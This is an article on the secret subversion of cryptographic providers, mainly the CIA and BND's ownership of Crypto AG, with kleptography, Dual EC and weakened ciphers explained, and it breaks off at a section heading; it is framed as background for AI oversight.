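# Secretly subverted security providers, from Crypto AG to Dual_EC_DRBG, and what they imply for AI oversight

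## Security intermediaries and the ways they can be subverted

A security intermediary is a company, standards body or operator that others rely on to protect their secrets and whose work they cannot fully check. Almost everyone who uses encryption depends on several. Subversion means that a third party, usually an intelligence service, secretly controls or weakens an intermediary for its own benefit. Two cases dominate the public record. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to governments. Cryptographers widely believe that the US National Security Agency (NSA) put a back door into Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a random-number generator in a US government standard. A back door is a deliberately hidden way to get around a system's protection. This history matters for AI oversight because some proposals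 would use new intermediaries to check AI developers' conduct without exposing their secrets.

### Ciphers, keys and random numbers

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling and unscrambling messages. It uses a key, a secret number that the sender and receiver share, and a different key scrambles the same message differently. Cryptographers measure key length in bits, or binary digits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each additional bit doubles that number. An eavesdropper who knows the cipher can always try the keys one by one, so key length limits how secure any cipher can be. Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, call this an unfair advantage for the defender, since a longer key adds little work for the user and a great deal for the attacker. Attackers therefore look for methods that don't require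 defeating the mathematics.

Some systems use a pair of keys. The owner publishes the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the private key, which is needed to decrypt it. The owner can also use the private key to sign a document, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

All these keys must be unpredictable. Software makes them from the output of a random-number generator, an algorithm that stretches a short secret seed into a long supply of unpredictable numbers. Anyone who can predict that output may be able to predict the keys. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (Ye, Green and colleagues, 2017) warns that a compromised generator can harm nearly any system built on top of it, however good the cipher.

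An accident in 2006 shows the scale of the problem. A maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, disabled two lines of code in the encryption library OpenSSL because a debugging tool had flagged them. Those lines supplied most of the fresh randomness for the library's random number generator. Schneier and colleagues recount that affected machines could then produce only 32,767 key pairs, few enough for an attacker to compute them all in advance. Although anyone could read the code, the mistake lasted until May 2008.

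### Who does the work, and what a buyer can test

Mathematicians design ciphers and generators, standards bodies choose among the designs, manufacturers and programmers build them into products, laboratories test the products, and operators run the services. In the United States, the central standards body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also runs validation, the official testing that a product follows a government cryptographic standard. NIST treats data behind unvalidated cryptography as unprotected, so a federal agency that needs encryption must buy a validated product. The manufacturer takes the product to a laboratory, which sends a test report to the validation programme. According to NIST's current list of products under test, the programme has no detailed information about a product until that report arrives.

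These rules affect far more than federal buyers. Every validated product must include an approved generator, and Ye and colleagues attribute the spread of a few NIST designs throughout the industry to that requirement. Buchanan adds in *Nobody But Us* that because companies trust the programme's certificates, it gives the US government influence over other people's encryption that Russia or Iran could hardly match.

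Buyers can confirm that a machine decrypts what it encrypts and that two machines can exchange messages, but a weak cipher passes both tests as easily as a strong one. They can also check whether the output looks random, but this catches only crude faults. Suppose a maker builds a generator that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with an excellent cipher, under one fixed key that the maker has kept. The maker can calculate every number in advance, yet the output will look random in any practical statistical test, because a good cipher's output looks random to anyone without the key.

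In *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, NIST specialists Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues (2010) cautioned that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator or replace cryptanalysis, the attempt by skilled people to break the design. People kept using the suite to certify generators, and NIST (2022) decided to revise the document to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators.

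Cryptanalysis gives better evidence, but it shows only that certain people tried to break a cipher and failed. It also requires a design that outsiders can study, which a buyer of secret equipment may never see. Outside review does make sabotage harder. According to Crypto Museum, a site on the history of cipher machines, it is extremely difficult today to rig a software cipher so that it both passes the existing tests and survives academic review.

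### Five points of control

A third party that wants to read protected messages can take hold of an intermediary's work at several places.

**Owning the maker** gives the widest control. An owner can choose the designs, decide which customers get which version, and pick who answers complaints. Crypto AG is the main example.

**The algorithm** itself can be weak by design. A designer who knows an attack that outsiders have not yet found can build a cipher that is vulnerable to it. This advantage tends to end when outsiders discover the attack themselves. IBM and the NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, when IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s, and academic researchers later found it independently.

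**A constant in a standard** is a narrower means of subversion. Many algorithms contain fixed numbers, and in some of these algorithms, whoever picks the numbers can keep a hidden advantage even though everything else is open to inspection. Dual EC has this flaw. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe it as mathematically certain to have a skeleton key, which would exist even if an honest designer had not kept it.

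**The implementation**, meaning the program or chip that carries out the algorithm, can make a sound design insecure. In some versions of Apple's operating systems, a duplicated line of code caused the software to skip the check of a server's signature, so an attacker on the network path could pose as the server. Schneier and colleagues see no sign of malice in that bug, but it would still be a good model for sabotage, because one insider could plant such a line and later call it a mistake.

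**The operation of the service** can be subverted even when every algorithm and program is sound. A certificate authority, for example, vouches that a public key belongs to a particular website. Someone who controls the authority can have it vouch for an impostor's key, and the user's software will then encrypt everything correctly for the wrong party.

Which of these points is subverted determines who is harmed. A weak standard exposes everyone who follows it, possibly including the saboteur's own side, while an altered copy of a program can target a single customer. The party that introduces a weakness also need not be the one that uses it. The Debian maintainer had no connection with the attackers who could later exploit his mistake.

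### Weaknesses that anyone can use, and weaknesses with a key

Some hidden weaknesses can be exploited by anyone who finds them, and the standard example is a short effective key. Military cipher systems of the 1980s typically had 128-bit keys, according to Crypto Museum, about twice the length needed at the time. A maker can let the customer enter a long key but design the machine so that the number of effectively different keys is much smaller. The customer is then protected from rivals only until one of them works out the effective key length and can search the keys too. By 1996, researchers had already reported breaking the 40-bit keys in export versions of web browsers within 30 hours on standard hardware, and within two seconds on specialised machines worth about $100,000.

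Other weaknesses can be exploited only with a secret. One example is the export edition of Lotus Notes 4.0, an office e-mail and document program of the 1990s. US rules limited exported products to 40-bit keys. Lotus used 64-bit keys, but its program encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key belonging to the NSA and attached the result to the message. The NSA could recover the 24 bits with its private key and then had to search only the remaining 40. Anyone else had to search all 64, which took about 17 million times as long. The receiving program would not decrypt the message properly if the NSA's portion was missing or wrong. Lotus described the arrangement in its technical documentation, so it was hardly covert, though many customers may not have known about it.

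Schneier and colleagues use "control" to mean a saboteur's power to limit who can exploit a weakness, even after it becomes public. They rated five known weaknesses, some deliberate and some accidental. Lotus Notes and Dual EC scored high on control, but both needed many cooperating people and were hard to pass off as innocent. The Debian error, Apple's duplicated line and Heartbleed, another OpenSSL bug, scored low on control, but they needed few people and were easy to pass off as innocent. The ratings are subjective and cover few cases, but the reason for the pattern is general. A programmer can plausibly forget a line of code, but would not accidentally generate a secret key that limits who can exploit a weakness.

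Intelligence officials call a weakness NOBUS, for "nobody but us," when they claim that only the agency that placed or found it can exploit it. Former NSA director Michael Hayden, whom Buchanan quotes, gave the example of an encryption flaw that still takes "four acres of Cray" supercomputers to exploit. He argued that the agency has no ethical or legal duty to get such a flaw repaired. But rivals can eventually buy that much computing power, and if a back door depends on a secret key, they can steal the key. Whether agencies can judge either risk well enough is much disputed.

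### Kleptography

Young and Yung (1996), in *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography*, turned the keyed back door into a subject of study. They called it kleptography: the use of cryptography to steal secrets from inside other cryptography. Their saboteur builds a device that leaks its user's private key through its ordinary output. They named the mechanism a SETUP, short for "secretly embedded trapdoor with universal protection". Verbücheln (2015), in *How Perfect Offline Wallets Can Still Leak Bitcoin Private Keys*, restates the conditions from their 1997 version, comparing an honest device with its rigged twin:

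1. The rigged device accepts the same inputs as the public specification prescribes.
2. It runs efficiently and contains the attacker's public key.
3. It does not contain the attacker's private key, which only the attacker knows.
4. Its outputs also fit the specification, yet they carry bits of the user's secret key that the attacker can easily extract.
5. Nobody except the attacker can distinguish its outputs from those of the honest device with any feasible amount of computation.
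6. Even someone who takes the device apart and finds the mechanism cannot work out past or future keys.

The trick works as follows in RSA, a widely used public-key system. An RSA public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. The key is secure only if the primes are hard to recover from *N*. The rigged device picks *p* and encrypts it with the attacker's public key. It then chooses *q* so that the leading digits of *N* are the encrypted *p*. The user publishes *N*, as every RSA user must. The attacker reads the leading digits, decrypts them to get *p*, and divides *N* by *p* to get *q*.

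Black-box testing, which examines only a device's inputs and outputs, cannot expose this. To anyone without the attacker's private key, the encrypted *p* looks like the arbitrary digits an honest device would produce. Reliably telling the two apart is as hard as breaking the attacker's encryption. *Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015) stresses that such attacks can be crippling even when the output is indistinguishable from that of a sound reference version. Isolating the device does not help either. Verbücheln showed that a rigged Bitcoin wallet with no internet connection could give away its private key in two ordinary signatures, which the owner has to publish to spend money.

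An inspector who can open the device and read its code may notice a public key that should not be there, so Schneier and colleagues regard kleptography as mainly a threat in closed hardware. They also point out a gap in Young and Yung's definition, which compares a suspect device with an honest specification. In Dual EC and Lotus Notes, the weakness is in the specification itself, so a product can follow it exactly and pass a conformance test with the back door intact.

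### Access by open proposal

Governments have also weakened encryption openly. IBM planned 64-bit keys for DES, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. Many people suspected that the NSA could break 56-bit keys, but every buyer could see the key length and take that suspicion into account.

Key escrow is a more elaborate open arrangement, in which third parties hold copies of users' keys and release them on legal authority. The best-known example was the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that the US government introduced in 1993. Under NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), two agents each held one component of every chip's unique key, and an official with authority for a wiretap could obtain both. According to the announcement that Godwin (1994) circulated, the agents were NIST itself and a division of the Treasury. The cipher was classified to stop anyone from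 building compatible devices without escrow, but NIST reported that outside cryptographers whom the government let examine it found no significant risk of a trap door.

The plan was at least open to public comment, and nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed it, as NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records. The government adopted the standard anyway but kept it voluntary, and the chip was defunct by 1996. Buchanan infers that after this public failure the NSA pursued the same goal in secret, through a highly classified effort against encryption that began around 2000. Preneel's *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (2026) lists weak implementations, undermined standards and hardware back doors among the agency's responses after 1994.

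## How the CIA and the BND bought and ran Crypto AG

Intelligence agencies gradually took control of Crypto AG. They made a handshake agreement with the firm's founder in the early 1950s, followed by a paid contract in 1960. The CIA and the BND jointly owned the firm from 1970, and the CIA owned it alone from 1994.

### The evidence

Public knowledge of the purchase comes mainly from a leak. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF in Germany and SRF in Switzerland reported on two secret accounts of the operation. In 2004 the CIA's internal historians finished the first, a 96-page study called *Minerva* after the agencies' code name for Crypto AG. German intelligence officials compiled the second, an oral history, in 2008. According to the Post's article, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, its reporters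 read all of the material, but their source allowed them to publish only excerpts. Kornbluh (2020), in *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*, urged the CIA to declassify *Minerva* because the leak had already made the operation public.

The best outside check on *Minerva* is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services. The GPDel obtained a copy of *Minerva* from the Swiss service and had no doubt that it was genuine, but found its passages on Switzerland often vague and sometimes wrong. German representatives had helped with *Minerva*, so the American and German accounts are not independent. Insiders who regarded the operation as a triumph wrote both. The accounts are therefore good evidence of what the agencies agreed and paid, but weaker evidence of whether either partner acted in good faith toward the other.

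Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, named after the operation's later code name, is the fullest public reconstruction. Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons, who wrote it, advised the journalists and cite several other BND papers. The papers of William Friedman, the NSA's first chief cryptologist, are a separate source for the years before 1970. According to the National Security Archive (2020), a research centre in Washington, the US government reclassified his collection after a writer found it in a library while researching a book published in 1982. In 2014 the NSA released more than 7,600 documents from Friedman's career, many of them heavily censored. *The Gentleman's Agreement* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) compares three differently censored copies of one report to recover passages missing from each.

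### From a handshake to a contract

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swedish inventor, made his fortune by selling the US Army the rights to a portable cipher machine during the Second World War. He and Friedman were close friends. In early 1951 Hagelin sent Washington a prototype whose wheels moved irregularly, which defeated the existing methods of breaking his machines. American codebreakers feared that he would sell it everywhere.

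*Negotiations with Mr. Hagelin* (1951), by the NSA's predecessor, the Armed Forces Security Agency, confirms that officials were discussing terms by May 1951. Friedman proposed that Hagelin keep selling all countries "readable" machines, the agencies' word for equipment they could break, while the CIA controlled sales of the new unreadable ones. Hagelin would report on his customers and receive $700,000. A committee in Washington rejected the plan twice, but Hagelin acted as though it had been approved.

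The sources disagree about when the understanding began. The Post dates it to a dinner at Washington's Cosmos Club in 1951, while Friedman dated a "gentlemen's understanding" to January 1954. Both dates could be right if the first was a promise between friends and the second a temporary arrangement with the NSA. In December 1953, Hagelin had met the NSA's director and agreed, among other things, to give the United States first refusal if he ever sold the company.

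Friedman's *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)* (1955) describes how he took an authorised proposal to Switzerland that February and Hagelin accepted it on the spot, saying he would rather have nothing in writing. Hagelin agreed not to sell secure machines to countries on an American list and to keep the NSA informed. In return, the NSA would write the manuals for his new CX-52 machine and vouch for it to NATO. He took no money, having told the Americans that he disliked being paid for not doing something. According to the BBC's *How NSA and GCHQ spied on the Cold War world*, British intelligence had also approved the proposal, and Hagelin also passed technical details and customers' names to GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency.

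The Americans soon broke their side of the bargain. The NATO endorsement never came, and NSA officials hesitated to hand over the list of forbidden countries because it was in effect a list of their targets. Unsold machines piled up in Hagelin's warehouse. By late 1957 he had quietly sold 347 of them to countries that were not supposed to get them.

The CIA took over the negotiations in 1958 and tried to buy the firm for $2 million through a German front man. That plan collapsed the next year, when accountants valued the company at less than that and the NSA withdrew its support. On 10 November 1960 the CIA and Hagelin signed a licensing agreement instead. Hagelin remained the owner and could sell anything to NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland, while a chart attached to the contract set out what he could sell to everyone else. The agreement ran for at least five years and then renewed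 annually.

Crypto Museum puts the payment at $600,000 for lost sales plus $75,000 a year for consultancy. The Post reports $855,000, a retainer of $70,000 a year and further payments of $10,000 for marketing. The $855,000 may include later compensation, since the CIA paid Hagelin extra when the NSA tightened the restrictions in 1963.

### The purchase

By the late 1960s the NSA was not only limiting sales of Crypto AG's machines but also designing ciphers for them. The CIA therefore had much to lose if Hagelin, now in his seventies, died or sold the company to someone else. In January 1967 a French cipher official offered to buy the company jointly with the Germans. Hagelin reported the offer to the CIA, which hesitated for two years. Then Wilhelm Göing of West Germany's cipher authority, the ZfCh, came to Washington and asked whether the Americans wanted to be partners. They agreed on condition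 that the French be excluded.

The BND could not cover its half of the price from its own budget, so it asked the German electronics company Siemens to provide the money and become a real 50% owner. Siemens backed out in December 1969, and the chancellor's intelligence coordinator then raised the money.

On 4 June 1970 Hagelin sold the company to the BND for 25 million Swiss francs, paid in three instalments. A memorandum of 12 June gave the CIA half the shares, and the agencies split the cost equally. The Post gives the price as about $5.75 million and Crypto Museum as about $7 million. The Post's figure is correct at the fixed exchange rate of the time, roughly 4.37 francs to the dollar. The higher figure probably comes from an earlier German estimate of 25 to 30 million francs.

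### How the owners stayed hidden

Hagelin had already built most of the disguise around 1950, to reduce his taxes. A holding company in Liechtenstein owned Crypto AG, and a local law firm, Marxer and Goop, supplied the holding company's nominal owner. Real ownership lay in bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper, so no register had to name anyone. The agencies kept this structure and put a chain of German intermediaries behind it. As Crypto Museum describes the chain, each link knew only the next one:

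| Intermediary | Part in the 1970 sale | Believed it was acting for |
|---|---|---|
| Marxer and Goop | Supplied the nominal owner of the holding company | The trustee firm |
| Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft, a Munich trustee firm | Bought the ownership rights from Hagelin's foundation | The German federal property administration |
| German federal property administration | Provided the money and passed the shares to the BND | The BND |

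The BND then transferred half the shares to the CIA without telling the trustee firm, so the firm's staff could honestly deny knowing about American involvement. The lawyers received an annual fee, which the BND history describes as payment more for their silence than for their work.

Siemens had refused to buy Crypto AG, but it agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked. The pretence was believable because Siemens also gave the company technical and business advice, for 5% of sales according to the Post. The partners planned to tell the French and Swedish intelligence services the same story. Around 2000, Crypto AG's chief executive, Armin Huber, used the secrecy as a defence, arguing that the Liechtenstein structure made outside involvement impossible.

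### Who knew

Few people at Crypto AG were "witting", the agencies' term for those who knew that intelligence services controlled the firm. Sture Nyberg, who ran the company from 1970 to 1975, was the only member of the new board who knew of the CIA's involvement. His successor, Heinz Wagner, came from Siemens and trained at the NSA before taking over. The Post concludes that every chief executive up to 2001 was witting, and that the company's last chief executive, Giuliano Otth, probably was too. Otth has declined to comment on the company's history.

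Oskar Stürzinger, the first chief engineer, also knew, and the partners later insisted on a witting head of research. Peter Frutiger held that post until Wagner fired him in 1977. According to *Minerva*, he had worked out the secret for himself, but in 2020 he told a Swiss newspaper that he had been fully witting and had cooperated with the CIA and NSA until his conscience made him leave.

The most important recruit was Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor. In 1979 he went to Munich for what he thought was a job interview with Crypto AG and Siemens. A BND officer took him aside and told him that the CIA and the BND secretly owned the company, and he agreed to join before leaving the room. He became Crypto AG's scientific adviser and met the NSA and ZfCh every six weeks.

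Almost all the rest of the more than 250 employees were unaware of the agencies' role, including the sales staff who travelled to the customer countries. The CIA distrusted Hagelin's son Bo, who had once expected to inherit the firm, and kept the sale from him. Bo died in a car crash near Washington in November 1970, and the Post found no sign of foul play.

### Running the partnership

The two agencies set policy at regular private conferences, which served as the real board meetings. The ZfCh influenced the machines' design through the Siemens advisers. The NSA did so through Intercom Associates, a CIA front company whose "consultants" visited the factory, and later through the American electronics firm Motorola. The BND kept the accounts and delivered the CIA's share of the profits in cash in an underground car park. The owners boosted sales with smear campaigns against competitors and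 with bribes, and one executive flew to Riyadh with ten Rolex watches. Sales rose from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975.

The partners did not fully trust each other. The NSA sent the ZfCh copies of intercepted messages, but each side decrypted them separately and did not share its results. In 1972 the NSA refused to explain how to break one of the company's machines, because the NSA had designed the cipher before the purchase. It agreed to do so the next spring, on condition that nobody wrote anything down. The Americans had also briefed GCHQ about the operation without telling the Germans, which caused a serious row in 1973.

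The Germans and Americans disagreed most deeply over spying on allies. The original agreement let every NATO country, along with Sweden and Switzerland, buy machines whose messages the agencies could not read. The BND wanted to keep this arrangement, but the NSA steadily removed countries from the protected list. By the late 1980s, the NSA's targets among Crypto AG's customers included the NATO members Belgium, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. Wolbert Smidt, a former senior BND official, complained in the German history that the Americans wanted to treat allies no differently from Third World countries.

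### The break-up

By 1992 the Germans had several reasons to leave the partnership. The profits that had once paid for other BND operations had disappeared, and a reunified Germany had more to lose if its European partners learned that it was helping to spy on them. Then Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler. The BND alone paid the $1 million for his release, after the White House blocked a CIA contribution. Once home, Bühler voiced his suspicions to the press.

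In May 1993 the BND's president, Konrad Porzner, told the CIA's director that the arrangement had to change. The partners signed the terms of separation that December, and the CIA paid $12 million in advance. In February 1994 the trustee firm valued the German half at $17.1 million. The CIA paid the balance on 30 June and received the remaining shares.

Widman had doubts about the new arrangement. According to Crypto Museum, he had always seen joint ownership as a way for the partners to keep each other "honest", and he wondered what a single owner would do about readable and unreadable equipment. He retired in January 1995, but not in protest, since he had announced the plan five years earlier. His argument has some force, since the BND knew what the company sold and objected to rigging machines for allies. But its objections failed to keep those allies on the protected list, and neither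 partner's role was to protect the customers whose messages both were reading.

The separation agreement entitled Germany to go on receiving intelligence from the operation, and the CIA maintains that it kept this promise. A BND officer whom Crypto Museum calls METAL disputed this in an internal document of 2009. He claimed that the Americans began to "improve" some of the algorithms as soon as the Germans had left, so that Germany could no longer read messages encrypted with them, and that only help from Swedish intelligence kept Germany from losing access altogether.

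The two claims are partly compatible, because the CIA could have handed over finished reports while changing the ciphers so that Germany could not decrypt messages itself. But the Post states that the Germans were soon cut off from the intelligence, which supports METAL. No algorithm from before and after the split is public, so his central claim remains one officer's testimony, though it describes exactly the risk that Widman had in mind.

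### The CIA alone

The CIA found a new trustee and continued the operation. By the mid-1990s Crypto AG was losing money and, according to *Minerva*, survived only on US government subsidies. These became risky because the CIA was moving them through Swiss banks while the United States was pressing Switzerland to crack down on money laundering.

The evidence for this last period is thinner. *Minerva*'s narrative ends in 1995, although it notes that the operation was still running at the turn of the century. The GPDel found that Swiss intelligence later had access to the firm's cipher secrets with American consent, which suggests that US control continued after 2001. The only public evidence that the CIA stayed until 2018 is the word of current and former officials who spoke to the Post.

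In 2018 the owners split up the business and sold it for a total of $50 million to $70 million, according to officials. Some of the managers bought the part that served the Swiss government and renamed it CyOne. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought the brand and the international business. He never learned who the sellers were. He had heard the old allegations but dismissed them as rumours, partly because he assumed that the many governments that were still customers had tested the machines. The original company went into liquidation in October 2019, less than four months before the story broke.

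## How Crypto AG's machines were weakened

Until the mid-1960s, American intelligence kept other countries' messages readable mainly by controlling which Crypto AG machines those countries could buy and how well they understood the machines. After that, NSA mathematicians changed the ciphers. Crypto Museum describes this as a move from a denial operation, which keeps good equipment from a target, to active measures, which supply it with bad equipment.

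### Strong machines for approved countries

The CX-52, Crypto AG's main product of the 1950s, was a mechanical machine with six wheels. Each wheel had a ring of pins, which the operator set to active or inactive according to the current key. When the operator entered a letter, the pins in the reading position determined how far the print wheel turned, and so which letter replaced the original. Then the wheels moved, so the next letter got a different shift. The cipher's strength depended largely on how hard it was to work out the wheels' movement.

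Hagelin sold several grades of this machine and kept track of them with secret suffixes that he left off the label. According to Crypto Museum's *Hagelin CX-52*, each wheel in the "a" model moved irregularly, by zero to five steps. In the weaker "b" model, all six wheels moved by the same number of steps. The "c" model was the weakest, because it worked like the M-209, Hagelin's wartime machine for the US Army. Among the pocket machines, Crypto Museum lists the CD-55 as a less secure version of the CD-57.

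The strongest version, the CX-52/RT, replaced the wheels with a reader for punched paper tape. If the tape holds truly random characters and nobody uses it twice, no amount of computing can break the cipher. Hagelin was supposed to sell this version only to friendly countries, but he didn't have the NSA's list of targets and assumed that Latin America was allowed. In 1960 he sold a large batch to Brazil. When the Americans objected, he persuaded the Brazilians to swap the machines for a model with a breakable cipher. By 1969, according to Crypto Museum, Argentina was the only target country still using an unbreakable machine.

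A customer who could not get a strong machine from Hagelin might buy one from another company. The agencies therefore did better if the customer stayed with Crypto AG and believed its machine was strong.

### Manuals that left out good advice

The CX-52 could be weakened through its settings. Any machine of this kind eventually returns to its starting position and repeats the same series of shifts. Suppose six wheels have 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47 positions, and each moves one position per letter. No two of these numbers share a factor, so the wheels return to their starting position only after 29 × 31 × 37 × 41 × 43 × 47 letters, or about 2.8 billion. The CX-52's wheels moved irregularly, which made them harder to follow but removed this guarantee. With badly chosen settings, the machine could fall into a short cycle and encrypt different parts of a long message with the same shifts. Codebreakers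 could then compare those parts.

A good manual would tell operators which settings to avoid. The Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020) says the NSA produced "alternative" manuals that exploited this weakness. Crypto Museum agrees that customers received different manuals but dates the practice later. In its account, the NSA never wrote the manuals it had promised Hagelin in 1955, and the NSA and CIA agreed to rewrite the instructions only in about 1963. A surviving manual that Crypto AG supplied to the French Gendarmerie in 1963 gives more advice on proper use than the one it sent to other customers. This fits Crypto Museum's account but doesn't prove who decided to give customers different advice or why.

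A customer could take the machine apart and find nothing wrong. Rijmenants (2007), a specialist in cipher machines, argued that it was impossible to rig an open mechanical design like the CX-52, although makers could have rigged the later electronic "black boxes". Owners could indeed examine every moving part, but the parts could all work as designed even if the design was weak, and owners could not see what another country's manual said.

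### The CX-52M

Peter Jenks, an NSA mathematician, designed such a weakness in 1965. His modified machine, the CX-52M, always produced a long cycle, so it seemed to fix the CX-52's known fault. But its wheels now moved in a pattern he could predict, which the NSA could use to break messages. Hagelin knew about the weakness and did not disclose it. Crypto AG advertised the CX-52M as the more secure model, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

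The change also made the agencies less dependent on their targets' mistakes. An operator with a misleading manual might still choose good settings by luck or skill, but no choice of settings on a CX-52M would remove the pattern.

### Shift-register ciphers

In the same year, Crypto AG decided to move to electronic machines because it expected to lose its customers otherwise. Its engineers had almost no experience with electronics, which gave the NSA an opportunity to design the cipher for them. The new machines used shift registers, as did many rival products at the time, including the Datotek and Siemens machines that Crypto Museum gives as examples.

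A shift register is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, the bits move one place to the left. The bit that drops off the left end is the output, and a rule determines the new bit that fills the empty cell on the right. In a linear-feedback shift register, the new bit is the sum of the bits in certain cells, counting 1 + 1 as 0. To encrypt a message, the sender adds the output to the message's bits in the same way. The receiver starts an identical register from the same key and adds its output to the encrypted bits, which cancels the sender's output and leaves the message.

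Here is a register with four cells that starts at 1000. The new bit is the sum of the first two cells.

| Step | Contents | Output | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 0001 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 3 | 0010 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 4 | 0100 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 5 | 1001 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The output runs 100010011010111 and then repeats, so its period is 15 bits. This is the most that four cells allow, because they have 16 possible states and a register containing 0000 would stay there forever. A register with *n* cells can have a period of up to 2^*n* − 1. With 16 cells it can run for 65,535 steps before it repeats, and with 100 cells for about 10^30, far longer than all the messages a government will ever send. The output also contains almost equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so it looks random in simple tests.

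Yet it is easy to predict. The first four output bits are the register's starting contents, so anyone who knows the rule and sees four bits can calculate all the rest. An attacker who doesn't know the rule needs only eight bits. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for the four cells, with the value 1 if the rule includes that cell and 0 if it doesn't. The first eight output bits are 10001001, and the last four of them reveal the rule:

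- The contents 1000 produced a new bit of 1, so *a* = 1.
- The contents 0001 produced 0, so *d* = 0.
- The contents 0010 produced 0, so *c* = 0.
- The contents 0100 produced 1, so *b* = 1.

The rule is therefore to add the first two cells. The same method solves a register of 100 cells from 200 bits of output, which is only 40 letters in a five-bit teleprinter code. The register's very long period gives no protection, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for the sequence to repeat.

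Designers can make this much harder by combining several registers or using rules that involve more than addition. The security of the result then depends on details that are hard to judge from outside. Jenks realised that a skilled mathematician could exploit that difficulty. According to the Washington Post's article in the Daily Herald, he proposed a circuit whose output would look like an endless random stream but would repeat often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. When the output repeats, two stretches of a message are encrypted with the same bits. Adding the two encrypted stretches together cancels those bits and leaves a mixture of two pieces of ordinary text, which codebreakers can often separate.

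The H-460, Crypto AG's first electronic machine, used an NSA cipher built on this idea. The Post dates its launch to 1967, and Crypto Museum to 1970. Crypto Museum's *H-460* describes the output as more or less predictable to the NSA, but the museum is still looking for a detailed description of the cipher. It therefore isn't publicly known whether the main flaw was a short, repeating sequence, as the Post's account suggests, or a long but predictable one like the CX-52M's.

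The HC-500 series, which followed in 1977, ran the cipher in software stored on chips, which made it easy to sell different ciphers in the same casing. According to Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-520*, the NSA supplied a secure version for the protected countries and a breakable one for nearly everyone else.

### The machines did not send out their keys

Dover and Aldrich conclude in *Cryptography and the Global South* that Crypto AG's machines produced weaker ciphers than customers expected, sometimes with shorter keys. Many accounts, including a 1998 magazine article by the journalist Wayne Madsen, claim instead that the machines secretly transmitted the customer's key along with each message. Crypto Museum considers this claim wrong for all but one of the company's machines. The exception, a voice encryptor called the CSE-280, hid the key in the signal that synchronised the two ends at the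 start of each transmission.

The agencies still had to intercept each message and do the computing to break it, although the Post reports that the rigged ciphers sometimes cut this work from months to seconds. Unlike the back door in Lotus Notes, these weaknesses had no secret key to keep other people out, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could find and exploit them. Cuban codebreakers probably did so with the H-460, starting in 1984.

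Customers could find them too. During the 1970s, several did.

### Complaints and repairs

By 1976 the Italians and Egyptians had noticed that the H-460's cipher was weak and demanded an explanation. Wagner, the chief executive, calmed them down and took the machines back for repair. Dave Frasier of the NSA designed a stronger cipher, and the company fitted a different version for each country. The differences stopped a customer from using its own machine to study a neighbour's. The NSA could still read every version, but it needed more computing power.

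Two years later Egypt complained about the T-450, a related machine for encrypting teleprinter links. Crypto AG's head of research panicked and offered the Egyptians another model, the CRT-320, but the NSA made him withdraw the offer because it could not read that machine's traffic. Meanwhile Jürg Spörndli, an engineer who did not know who owned the company, had repaired the T-450's cipher so well that the NSA could not break it. After an internal row, Frasier's repair, which the NSA could read, was chosen instead. Crypto Museum's *T-450* recounts that the head of research took Frasier's version to Cairo and presented it as his own invention.

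In February 1979 Spörndli found a much more serious problem. He could break the HC-500 machines if he knew roughly 100 characters of a message. This is called a known-plaintext attack. An attacker can get such text because governments often begin messages with standard phrases or later publish texts they first sent in code. The attacker compares the known text with its encrypted version to recover the cipher's output for those characters, as with the eight bits in the example above, and can then work out the key. A good cipher withstands this attack even when the attacker knows vast amounts of text.

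Crypto AG had already sold more than 1,700 of these machines, and Jenks had intended the cipher to last at least 20 years. Frasier designed a replacement that defeated Spörndli's attack. To install it in the portable HC-520, an engineer had to remove three memory chips and solder in new ones. The NSA and its German partner could still break the revised cipher, but with considerably more difficulty.

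The Argentine Navy found the same weakness that June and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. He immediately offered Frasier's replacement, and the Argentines accepted it. According to Crypto Museum, they mainly wanted to use the attack against neighbouring countries, and they asked Crypto AG not to warn those countries.

In these cases, the NSA's repair removed the weakness the customer had found but left another that the agency could exploit. The customer could confirm that its own attack no longer worked, but this was little evidence that the cipher would resist attacks it had not thought of. A complaint could even strengthen the customer's trust, because the company had responded quickly and the new cipher was better than the old one.

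### The engineers who built stronger ciphers

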